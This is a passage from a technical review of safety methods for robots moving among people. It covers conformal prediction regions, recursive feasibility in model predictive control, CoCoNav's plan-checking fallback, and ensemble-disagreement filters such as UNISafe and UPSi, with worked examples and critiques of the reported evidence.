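Each new forecast adds one more term to the maximum, so the set of permitted positions can grow but never shrink. After the robot carries out the first action of its plan, the remaining actions still satisfy every constraint. A feasible plan at the start therefore guarantees a feasible plan at every later step, a property called recursive feasibility. The predictive filter by Wabersich and Zeilinger achieves the same with a terminal set of states that remain safe forever. Stamouli and colleagues need no such set because their mission has a fixed end and every plan extends to it. The plans get shorter as the end approaches, which is why the method's name includes "shrinking horizon".

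That fixed end is also the method's main restriction. A delivery robot that always plans four seconds ahead adds a new final step each time it replans, and that step has no older regions to loosen its constraint. The first plan must also be feasible, and it is the hardest to find because it relies on the longest forecasts. The theorem also assumes that people do not react to the robot and that the robot moves exactly as modelled.

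If one of the regions is wrong, which may happen in a share $\delta$ of missions, the overlap may not contain the person. If two regions do not overlap, the constraint can allow the robot to drive anywhere. An engineer could use this as a warning, since if two regions for the same person and moment do not overlap, at least one must have missed the person.

In simulation, 973 of 1,000 test trajectories stayed inside all the regions, above the 90% target. The researchers then compared their planner with the one by Lindemann and colleagues on one of these trajectories, in a 20-step mission lasting 2.5 seconds. The older planner first classified its destination as safe, then as unsafe two steps later, which left it without a feasible plan. The new planner stayed feasible throughout. A single trajectory does not show how often the older planner fails this way, but the claim that the new one stays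 feasible depends on the proof.

Later work has not extended this result to robots that run indefinitely among people. *Conformal Prediction-Based MPC for Stochastic Linear Systems* (2025) proves recursive feasibility for linear systems subject to random disturbances. In the proof, each new plan drops the first step of the old one and adds a final step from a known controller that keeps the system within a terminal set. This works because the constraints for future steps are known in advance, which is not true of constraints that depend on a pedestrian's next forecast. *HumanHalo* (2025), a planner for small drones among people, assumes recursive feasibility and reports that its planning problem stayed feasible in all nominal runs.

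*Heterogeneous Predictor-based Risk-Aware Planning with Conformal Prediction in Dense, Uncertain Environments* (2025) also assumes feasibility in its safety theorem. It uses accurate but slow predictors for the obstacles most likely to cause a collision and leaves obstacles of negligible risk out of the constraints. Fewer discs leave more room to move, but the guarantee covers only the obstacles still in the constraints.

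### Less confidence further ahead

The discs at the end of the horizon are the largest, although the robot will usually replace that part of its plan before acting on it. In their work on time-aware planning, Liang and colleagues therefore require less confidence for later steps. Over a horizon $H$, the confidence level falls in a straight line:

$$
c(t)=c_{\text{end}}+(c_{\text{start}}-c_{\text{end}})\Bigl(1-\frac{t}{H}\Bigr).
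$$

Suppose the radii in the corridor example have 90% coverage and the errors follow a bell curve. If the confidence level falls from 90% for the present to 50% for four seconds ahead, the four-second radius shrinks from 0.8 m to 0.44 m. This opens the gap to a width of 0.32 m for the robot's centre. The robot can head for the gap and check again with better forecasts as it gets closer.

Liang and colleagues use this schedule in a planner that grows a tree of possible paths by random sampling. The planner accepts a new branch only if the branch avoids every disc at the confidence level for its arrival time. The robot drives the first segment and then builds a new tree, so it carries out only the steps with the highest confidence.

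For a 50-step path whose confidence falls from 99% to 80%, the union bound on the risk is 5.3, which is above 1 and so doesn't limit the risk. Replanning makes the later confidence levels less important, but the planner's adaptive radii guarantee only average coverage. The schedule therefore gives the robot room to plan but doesn't guarantee that a whole path is safe.

The second planner works on a grid with a fixed calibration set. A cell's confidence at a given moment is the share of calibration errors smaller than the cell's distance to the nearest forecast position. The planner groups consecutive safe moments into intervals, which is much faster than searching every moment separately, and it can balance route length against confidence. Conformal prediction guarantees the stated coverage for a confidence level fixed in advance, but not necessarily for one that the planner lowers whenever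 a scene is crowded, because forecasts may be worse in those scenes.

The experiments are only illustrations, with no success rates over many runs. In one run with three moving obstacles, the sampling planner avoided them all, while a version that checked confidence only after building its path had a collision.

### Checking the plan after making it

*CoCoNav* separates finding a plan from deciding whether the robot may carry it out. The planner is an MPC in which the discs are penalties, so it always returns a plan, even if that plan enters a disc. A second component checks the finished plan. For every person and every step up to the horizon, the distance between the robot's edge and the person's forecast edge must be at least

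$$
d_{\text{safe}}+q+\varepsilon ,
$$

where $d_{\text{safe}}$ is the required clearance, $q$ the conformal radius for that number of steps ahead, and $\varepsilon$ a small reserve.

If the plan fails, the system runs the same check on a library of prepared manoeuvres, which include holding still, slowing down, and braking straight ahead or in a turn. From those that pass, it chooses one with a large margin, with some preference for suitable speed and smooth movement. If none passes, the robot brakes within its acceleration limits. The system checks this emergency braking too, and if it fails, records that no certified action was available. The robot then carries out the first action of the selected manoeuvre, and the process repeats.

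Both the soft planner and the check use radii from the proportional-integral update. The system calculates one score for the whole crowd, the square root of the sum of each person's squared forecast error. This score is at least as large as any individual error, so one radius covers everyone. But the score grows with the size of the crowd. If the forecasts for 12 people are each 0.3 m off, the score is 1.04 m, while the largest individual error is 0.3 m. Using the largest error as the score would cover everyone just as well and leave the robot much more room.

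The proof bounds the share of steps at which the robot is closer to someone than $d_{\text{safe}}$. Let $V_k$ be 1 if this happens at step $k$ and 0 otherwise. Similarly, $B_k$ marks steps with an undetected person, and $N_k$ marks steps with no certified action. Over $T$ steps,

$$
\frac1T\sum_k V_k\ \le\ \delta+r_T+\frac1T\sum_k\,(B_k+N_k).
$$

If everyone is detected, the action is certified, and the one-step forecast errors are within the radius, the robot stays far enough away by the triangle inequality. A violation can therefore occur only if at least one of these conditions fails. With $\delta=0.1$, undetected people at 2% of steps, and no certified action at 5%, violations occur at no more than 17% of steps plus $r_T$.

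The term $r_T$ allows for the time the adaptive radius needs to reach its long-run miss rate, and it shrinks very slowly. For large $T$ it is roughly

$$
\frac{\pi\,C_{\text{sat}}}{2\ln T},
$$

where $C_{\text{sat}}$ sets how many excess misses the method tolerates before the radius becomes infinite. With $C_{\text{sat}}=1$, $r_T$ is 23 percentage points after 1,000 steps and still 11 after a million. With $C_{\text{sat}}=0.1$ it is under 3 points after 1,000 steps, but the radius becomes infinite much sooner, and then no plan can pass the check. The practical value of the bound is that it counts infeasible moments openly instead of assuming that they never occur.

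The researchers tested CoCoNav in a simulated 10 m square with 4, 8 or 12 pedestrians, who walked towards the robot, across its path or in random directions. They ran ten trials in each of the nine settings. CoCoNav reached its goal in 83 of the 90 trials and collided in two. Its success rate was at least 80% in every setting. With 12 people crossing its path, it succeeded in eight of ten trials, while two of the other planners succeeded in only one each.

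Large uncertainty regions can keep a robot from reaching its goal in time. With eight people walking towards the robot, ACP-MPC, the adaptive conformal planner by Dixit and colleagues, had few collisions but never reached its goal within the time limit. It took 102 seconds on average, compared with 39 for CoCoNav, and its adaptive radii repeatedly became infinite. In a separate test with eight people walking in random directions, only the method for setting the radii varied. The success rate was 20% with the original adaptive method and 100% with either the proportional update alone or the proportional-integral one. Most of the benefit therefore came from avoiding infinite radii, and the integral part made little difference.

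Another test in a crowd of eight isolated the effect of the check.

| Planner | Average smallest distance to a person | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Very high penalties, no check | 0.65 m | 46.8 s |
| Soft penalties, no check | 0.52 m | 26.8 s |
| Soft penalties and check | 0.56 m | 28.8 s |

Soft penalties clearly made the robot faster. The evidence for the check is weaker, because a 4 cm difference could easily be chance if this test also had ten trials per planner. The researchers do not report collision rates for this comparison, how often a plan failed the check, or how often no certified action existed. The last two figures would show whether the regions still left the robot room to move, and the last is also needed to calculate the bound.

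Two collisions in 90 trials are compatible with a true rate between about 0.3% and 8%. The paper does not state the distance below which a trial counted as a collision. The robot and pedestrian radii add up to 0.6 m, so if the distances in the table are measured from centre to centre, the average run with the full system included an overlap. The crowds were also sparse, with twelve people in 100 m², or 0.12 per square metre. This is less than a quarter of the density at which the reactive planner became inadequate in Trautman's dining hall.

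The researchers also ran the system on a four-legged robot with 12 motorised joints, a laser scanner and a camera. Its onboard computers detected and tracked people 10 times a second and ran the planner 50 times a second, which shows that the method is fast enough for a real robot. The paper gives no number of runs, success rate or collision rate for the hardware trial, so the trial is not evidence of safety. The calibration also does not account for errors in perception or in the robot's estimate of its own state, which the researchers name as a limitation.

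### A learned policy in place of the MPC

CoCoNav's nominal controller is an MPC, and its experiments include no reinforcement-learning policy. An engineer could replace the MPC with a policy such as GA3C-CADRL by simulating the policy against the forecasts, as Strawn and colleagues do, and checking the resulting path. The bound would still hold, because its proof uses only the distances of the selected manoeuvre, not how it was produced. Strawn and colleagues' filter network could also supply the plan, with the library providing the fallback manoeuvre that their design lacks.

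The MPC's penalties depend on the current radii, so its plans tend to stay outside the discs. GA3C-CADRL does not receive the radii and would probably fail the check more often than the MPC. The robot would then alternate between the policy's actions and braking, and might more often reach places where no manoeuvre passes the check. Each such moment adds to the bound. Giving the policy the radii as inputs and training it with the check switched on could reduce this problem.

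An engineer could also make the check less demanding by testing the policy's next action followed by a braking manoeuvre, rather than a 12-step simulation of GA3C-CADRL that the robot may never follow. Model predictive shielding, a method by Osbert Bastani, is based on this idea and switches to a fallback when such a check fails. In the corridor, the robot could keep approaching the pair as long as it could still stop outside their discs, even though the gap four seconds ahead was closed. By the time it had to brake, the forecast for the meeting would cover a shorter time and the gap might have opened.

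## Telling uncertain situations from familiar ones

In work on robot safety, a "high-uncertainty region" can mean either an area where a person may soon be, such as a conformal disc around the person's predicted position, or a set of situations in which a model has little relevant experience. A robot can steer around the area, but in an unfamiliar situation both the forecasts and the discs around them may be wrong.

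The two meanings come from two sources of error. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness that remains however much data an engineer collects. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2018) gives the example of a pedestrian who may turn left or right. Even unlimited recordings would leave some of these choices ambiguous, because the robot cannot observe what she intends. Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge caused by gaps in the data, and more data would remove it. The paper's example is an uncooperative pedestrian on a personal vehicle, a case absent from the model's training data.

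The basic conformal filter draws a disc around each person's predicted position. The disc's radius depends on the predictor and the number of steps ahead, but not on the individual person, as the formula in *Heterogeneous Predictor-based Risk-Aware Planning with Conformal Prediction in Dense, Uncertain Environments* shows. A steady walker and an erratic child therefore get the same disc, and so does someone on a scooter, even if the calibration set contains no scooters. Some of the calibration error may come from gaps in the training data, so the radius may include some margin for what the predictor hasn't learned, but that margin is the same in familiar and unfamiliar situations.

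### Coverage within groups

Suppose that 90% of people walk steadily, with forecast errors spread evenly between 0 and 0.3 m, and 10% move erratically, with errors spread evenly between 0.8 and 1.5 m. An engineer records 999 people, 900 steady and 99 erratic, and asks for 90% coverage. The radius is the 900th smallest error, since $\lceil 1000\times 0.9\rceil=900$. This is the largest steady error, just under 0.3 m. A disc of this radius around the forecast position achieves 90% coverage overall, but it contains almost every steady walker and misses every erratic one.

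A stricter failure probability gives small groups some protection. If a group makes up a share $w$ of the population, and at most a share $\delta$ of all people are missed, then even if every miss falls in that group,

$$
P(\text{miss}\mid\text{group})\ \le\ \frac{\delta}{w}.
$$

For the erratic 10% of walkers, $\delta=0.1$ allows a miss rate of 100%, and $\delta=0.01$ allows 10%. Even $\delta=0.01$ allows a 100% miss rate for a group that makes up 1% of the population. The stricter setting also gives everyone a large radius, about 1.43 m, although 0.27 m would cover 90% of the steady walkers.

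Scaled scores let the radius vary. The engineer divides each error by an estimate $s(x)$ of how hard the person in situation $x$ is to forecast:

$$
R=\frac{\lVert y-\hat y\rVert}{s(x)},\qquad \text{radius}=s(x)\,C .
$$

If $s$ is 0.2 m for steady walkers and 1 m for erratic ones, the 90% quantile of the scores is about 1.37, and the radii are 0.27 m and 1.37 m. The discs now cover 91% of steady walkers and 81% of erratic ones. This is a large improvement, but the guarantee still applies only to the overall 90% coverage. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) likewise notes that some refinements of conformal prediction improve coverage for particular cases in practice but still aim at average coverage.

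To guarantee 90% in both groups, the engineer can calibrate each group separately, which gives radii of about 0.27 m and 1.43 m. The robot has to recognise which group a person belongs to before it draws the disc, and each group needs enough recordings of its own. In the example, the 99 erratic recordings are just enough for a finite radius at $\delta=0.01$.

### Separate intervals for separate scenarios

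*Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees* (Shu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calibrates by traffic scenario instead of by type of person. The researchers used nuPlan, a dataset with over 1,300 hours of real driving, and sorted its scenes into lane changes, intersections, roundabouts and normal driving. The predictor forecast several possible paths for each vehicle over eight seconds. For each scenario, they measured errors along and across the route and fitted a copula, a function describing how errors at different steps depend on each other. This gives joint coverage of a whole path without a union bound over the steps.

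| Scenario | Coverage, 80% target | Coverage, 90% target | Coverage, 95% target | Average area, 90% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane change | 82.7% | 88.3% | 93.7% | 233 m² |
| Intersection | 83.0% | 91.6% | 95.8% | 691 m² |
| Roundabout | 84.8% | 92.8% | 96.5% | 118 m² |
| Normal driving | 91.1% | 96.9% | 99.0% | 96 m² |

Vehicles at intersections needed regions seven times as large as those in normal driving, which is good evidence that one interval would fit all traffic poorly. The coverage is less even than Shu and colleagues suggest when they call it very close to the target. Coverage for lane changes fell short at two of the three levels, and normal driving had much more coverage than necessary. They did not test a single pooled calibration, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

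A safety filter could hardly use these regions as they are. A disc of 691 m² has a radius of about 15 m, enough to block most intersections. The true path also counts as covered if it lies within the region around any one of the predicted paths, so a filter would have to avoid all of the regions.

Shu and colleagues therefore added a component that cuts off each forecast where it becomes unreliable. With intervals for 80% coverage, it kept the first 3.9 seconds in normal driving, 2.5 at roundabouts, 1.1 at intersections and 0.8 in lane changes. With intervals for 95% coverage, it kept only 0.3 seconds even in normal driving. The cut-off depends heavily on the chosen coverage level as well as the scenario.

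### Why exact coverage for every case is impossible

An engineer could divide the scenarios further, by speed, age or distance from a doorway, and might hope to arrive at 90% coverage for each individual situation. Angelopoulos and colleagues set out in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* why this fails. Suppose a method guarantees, whatever the distribution of the data, that

$$
P\bigl(Y\in \mathcal C(X)\mid X\bigr)\ \ge\ 1-\delta
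$$

for the situation $X$ at hand, where $Y$ is the person's true position and $\mathcal C(X)$ the region. If no exact situation has a positive probability of occurring, as with positions and speeds measured on a continuous scale, then for every situation $x$ and every position $y$,

$$
P\bigl(y\in \mathcal C(x)\bigr)\ \ge\ 1-\delta .
$$

The calibration set almost certainly contains no exact match for $x$. For any position $y$, however odd, the data would look practically the same if people in situations extremely close to $x$ always ended up at $y$. A method that works for every possible data distribution must therefore include $y$ in its region at least 90% of the time when $\delta=0.1$. In a station hall, this would block at least 90% of the floor on average. On an unbounded plane, the expected area of the region is infinite.

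*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) credits earlier versions of this result to Vovk and to Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman. It also describes how to avoid this limitation by assuming that similar situations have similar error distributions. A method can then use errors from nearby situations, and its coverage for each case approaches the target as the data grow. The assumption is reasonable for a person walking slightly faster than most, but it is of little use for someone on a scooter if the nearest recorded situations all involve people on foot. In that case, the robot needs to detect that it has no relevant data.

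### Slowing down when the networks disagree

A neural network that outputs its own variance can still output a low variance for unfamiliar inputs. *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance* (Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues, 2017) explains that training fits the variance only to the available data. A scaled score has the same weakness if a network outputs $s(x)$.

Kahn and colleagues instead measured how much several networks disagree. In bootstrapping, each network trains on its own random sample of the data, drawn with replacement. The networks tend to disagree more where data are scarce. Dropout produces variety with less computation by switching off randomly chosen units in a network, so that repeated passes over the same input give different outputs. Dropout alone underestimates the uncertainty, so Kahn and colleagues combined it with bootstrapping.

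Their networks take a camera image and a planned sequence of actions and output a score $f$, which the logistic function $L(f)=1/(1+e^{-f})$ turns into a collision probability. The planner uses a more pessimistic probability,

$$
\tilde P=L\bigl(\text{mean}(f)+\lambda\,\text{sd}(f)\bigr),
$$

and adds a cost proportional to $\tilde P v^2$, where $v$ is the robot's speed. If the mean score is −3 and all networks agree, $\tilde P$ is 4.7%. If the scores have a standard deviation of 2 and $\lambda=1$, it rises to 27%. To keep the collision cost the same, the robot has to slow down to 42% of its earlier speed.

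Kahn and colleagues wanted to make training less destructive by having the robot learn from collisions at low speed. In a simulation with one cylindrical obstacle, a small quadrotor that accounted for disagreement collided at lower speeds during training. They also tried replacing the disagreement with a constant. Small constants did not improve safety, and one large enough to do so made the quadrotor much too slow. This control suggests that the benefit came from recognising particular situations rather than from general caution.

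The tests on real vehicles were small and used only stationary obstacles. With the method, a quadrotor learning to pass a single obstacle collided less, especially at high speed, but took longer to approach its target speed. A model car had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 m/s, based on two training runs with the method and two without. By the end of training, both versions of the car avoided collisions in almost 70% of runs.

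Lütjens and colleagues applied the idea to moving agents. Two of them, Everett and How, had also developed GA3C-CADRL. They trained five LSTMs to predict the collision probability of each of 11 possible movements, and ran each network 20 times with different units switched off. The resulting 100 predictions took 32 milliseconds in total. The robot then chose the movement with the lowest value of

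$$
200\,\text{Var}(P_{\text{coll}})+25\,\text{mean}(P_{\text{coll}})+2\,t_{\text{goal}},
$$

where $t_{\text{goal}}$ is the estimated time to the goal. A standard deviation of 10 percentage points in the predicted probability costs as much as an eight-point increase in its mean, or as one extra unit of travel time. Unlike Kahn and colleagues, they did not multiply the uncertainty by speed, because slowing down is not always safe, for example on a motorway. Their robot steers away from the uncertain side instead.

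The weight reaches 200 only at the end of training. It starts strongly negative, so the robot seeks uncertain movements and gathers experience of them. In a difficult test with a static obstacle close to the start, the policy collided in 80% of runs with a fixed weight, and the rising weight led to a better solution.

The robot trained with one other agent that followed a cooperative avoidance rule. Under these conditions, the uncertainty summed over the 11 movements averaged 0.363. It rose to 0.820 when the researchers added sensor noise, 1.37 when they hid the other agent's velocity, 1.93 when they dropped a fifth of the observations, and 2.41 when they hid the other agent's position. The robot collided less often than a version without the variance term in every test except the one with dropped observations, where the two collided about equally often.

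All four are sensor faults, although the abstract describes a policy that cautiously avoids pedestrians with unseen behaviour. In the one test of unfamiliar behaviour, the researchers replaced the cooperative agents with uncooperative ones, and the uncertainty did not rise significantly. They suggest that dropout may have been overconfident, or that the behaviour may not have been new to the networks, since cooperative agents also walk straight when they are far away. They do not give a collision rate for this test, which would help to decide between these explanations. Yao and colleagues found that the same change can be dangerous for policies that have learned to rely on others to make way.

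### Disagreement as a constraint

Both of these methods treat uncertainty as a penalty that enough time saved can outweigh. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) treats it as a constraint instead. The paper's filter, UNISafe, uses a world model, a neural network that compresses camera images into a short list of numbers, called the latent state, and predicts how an action will change that state. Such a model can predict a familiar-looking future from an unfamiliar situation. In one simulated example, a car entered a forbidden zone that was missing from the training data, and the model's next prediction placed it back on safe ground.

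UNISafe measures disagreement among $K$ networks that each predict a distribution $\hat f_k$ for the next latent state:

$$
u=H\Bigl(\frac1K\sum_{k}\hat f_k\Bigr)-\frac1K\sum_{k}H(\hat f_k).
$$

$H$ is an entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. The first term is the total uncertainty, and the second is the average randomness that the networks predict. So $u$ is zero when all the networks predict the same distribution, even a wide one, and large when they predict narrow distributions in different places. The filter treats a transition as a failure if $u$ exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$, just as it does a known hazard such as a falling block. UNISafe then learns the same kind of safety value as the filters of Tabbara and colleagues, but counts both kinds of failure, and switches to a fallback policy when the value gets too low.

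To set the threshold with conformal prediction, the engineer first finds, for each calibration trajectory, the level of $u$ that, say, 95% of its steps stay below. The threshold is a conformal quantile of these levels. With a failure probability of 0.1, at least 90% of new trajectories from the same distribution will have no more than 5% of their steps above the threshold. This limits false alarms in familiar situations, but not how many unfamiliar situations go unnoticed, because the calibration set contains none.

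Seo and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. They ran each version from 1,000 random starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Known failures and disagreement | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
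| Known failures and total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

Adding disagreement prevented a third of the failures that still occurred with the ordinary filter. A filter that also avoided ordinary randomness (last row) had about as few failures, but it left more than a quarter of the tasks unfinished, which is why the two kinds of uncertainty need separating. The researchers also replayed 50 failed attempts at the block-stacking game Jenga on a real robot arm, and the tower fell less often with UNISafe than with the ordinary filter. One simulated attempt in five still failed with UNISafe, and the researchers state that only the detection threshold, not the complete filter, has a statistical guarantee.

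Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, add a similar constraint to the smallest-change filter from model predictive control. Gronauer and colleagues had already required the forecasts of every network in an ensemble to stay within the permitted states. The weakness, according to Frauenknecht and colleagues, is that the optimiser may find a plan that appears safe only because it passes through states where the networks are inaccurate. Their filter, UPSi, also requires the plan to stay in a "certain set". For a single state variable, with predicted noise variance $\sigma^2$ and variance $d^2$ between the networks' mean forecasts, the condition is

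$$
\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+d^2}\ \ge\ \xi ,
$$

and for several variables the filter averages a matrix version of this ratio. The threshold $\xi$ was 0.7 or 0.9 in the experiments. If $d^2=0.01$ and $\sigma^2=0.09$, the ratio is 0.9 and the plan passes. If the noise variance is only 0.01, the same disagreement gives 0.5 and the plan fails. The filter therefore tolerates more disagreement where it expects more noise. In a crowd, the same rule would be more lenient towards an erratic child than a steady walker, which may not be what an engineer wants.

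The main theorem is that the predicted regions contain every state the robot can reach if, inside the certain set, the networks have negligible bias and do not underestimate the noise. The regions contained all 100,000 simulated trajectories in a test with a pole balanced on a cart, where the researchers knew the necessary constants and had trained on plentiful data.

A simplified UPSi led to fewer constraint violations than the filter by Gronauer and colleagues while policies were training on three simulated tasks, and the policies earned about as much reward. It also failed to find a plan less often: in 0.75% of steps instead of 7.15% with the cart, 0.04% instead of 0.56% with a pendulum, and 0.42% instead of 0.65% with a drone. UPSi has an extra constraint, which should make plans harder to find, but it probably failed less often because it intervened more and so kept the robot where plans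 exist. The two filters also used different solvers, and UPSi's solver could break constraints in return for a heavy penalty, which makes it easier to find a plan.

Frauenknecht and colleagues acknowledge that the simplifications break the formal guarantee. If UPSi has no new plan and has used up its previous one, it carries out the policy's action unchecked. A robot among people would need a fallback manoeuvre. A single optimisation for the drone took between 10 and 26 seconds, far too long for use in flight.

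Neither filter forecasts pedestrians, but an engineer could include the disagreement among an ensemble of trajectory predictors in a conformal filter's scale $s(x)$. The discs would then grow when the predictors disagreed about a person's path. Average coverage would still hold for exchangeable data. For a person unlike anyone in the recordings, the larger disc would be a sensible precaution, but its coverage would not be guaranteed.

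### Networks that agree and are wrong

All of these methods rely on networks disagreeing when they are wrong. For $K$ forecasts $\hat y_k$ with mean $\bar y$, the average squared error splits exactly into two parts:

$$
\frac1K\sum_k\lVert\hat y_k-y\rVert^2=\lVert\bar y-y\rVert^2+\frac1K\sum_k\lVert\hat y_k-\bar y\rVert^2 .
$$

Disagreement between networks doesn't measure the error they share. If five networks have learned from people who step aside for robots, all five may forecast that the next person will step aside, and their forecasts may agree to within a few centimetres. If that person walks straight on, the forecasts will all be wrong by perhaps a metre. Training the networks on different samples of the same recordings doesn't fix this if none of the recordings show someone walking straight on.

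In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested the problem in world models of the type that UNISafe uses. On four simulated movement tasks, they let the models predict 50 steps ahead without new observations and compared the predicted body positions with the true ones. When a prediction started from an unfamiliar state, disagreement was high at first but soon fell to the level seen with familiar states, while the true error remained high. Even from familiar starting states, errors built up over the 50 steps while disagreement stayed low. The models also predicted higher rewards than the same actions earned in the simulator.

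Berger and colleagues think the predictions drift towards regions of the latent space with plenty of training data, where the networks agree whether or not the real robot is there. They describe their evidence for this drift as qualitative, but the gap between disagreement and error was measured. That gap is strong evidence against treating low disagreement late in a long prediction as a sign of accuracy.

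This finding weakens the case for UNISafe but does not refute it. The safety value depends on the worst moment in a predicted future, so a single step above the threshold counts even if disagreement falls afterwards. The filter also checks the transition caused by an action, not just whether the resulting state looks familiar. These features help when a prediction enters unfamiliar territory abruptly, but not when errors accumulate over many steps that each stay below the threshold, as they did from the familiar starting states. Seo and colleagues themselves warn that a prediction can be wrong even if the filter classifies it as familiar.

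UPSi is less exposed to this failure because its networks predict physical quantities such as position and speed. In Berger and colleagues' example of such a model, a prediction from an unfamiliar state became unstable, and disagreement grew with the error. But the theorem behind UPSi assumes that networks that agree have negligible bias, so it cannot be used to answer the objection.

A more direct check is to compare each forecast with what the person then does, as the adaptive intervals and Adaptive Conformal Filtering do with their own predictions. This reveals an error that all the predictors share, which does not show up as disagreement between them, but only after the person has departed from the forecast.
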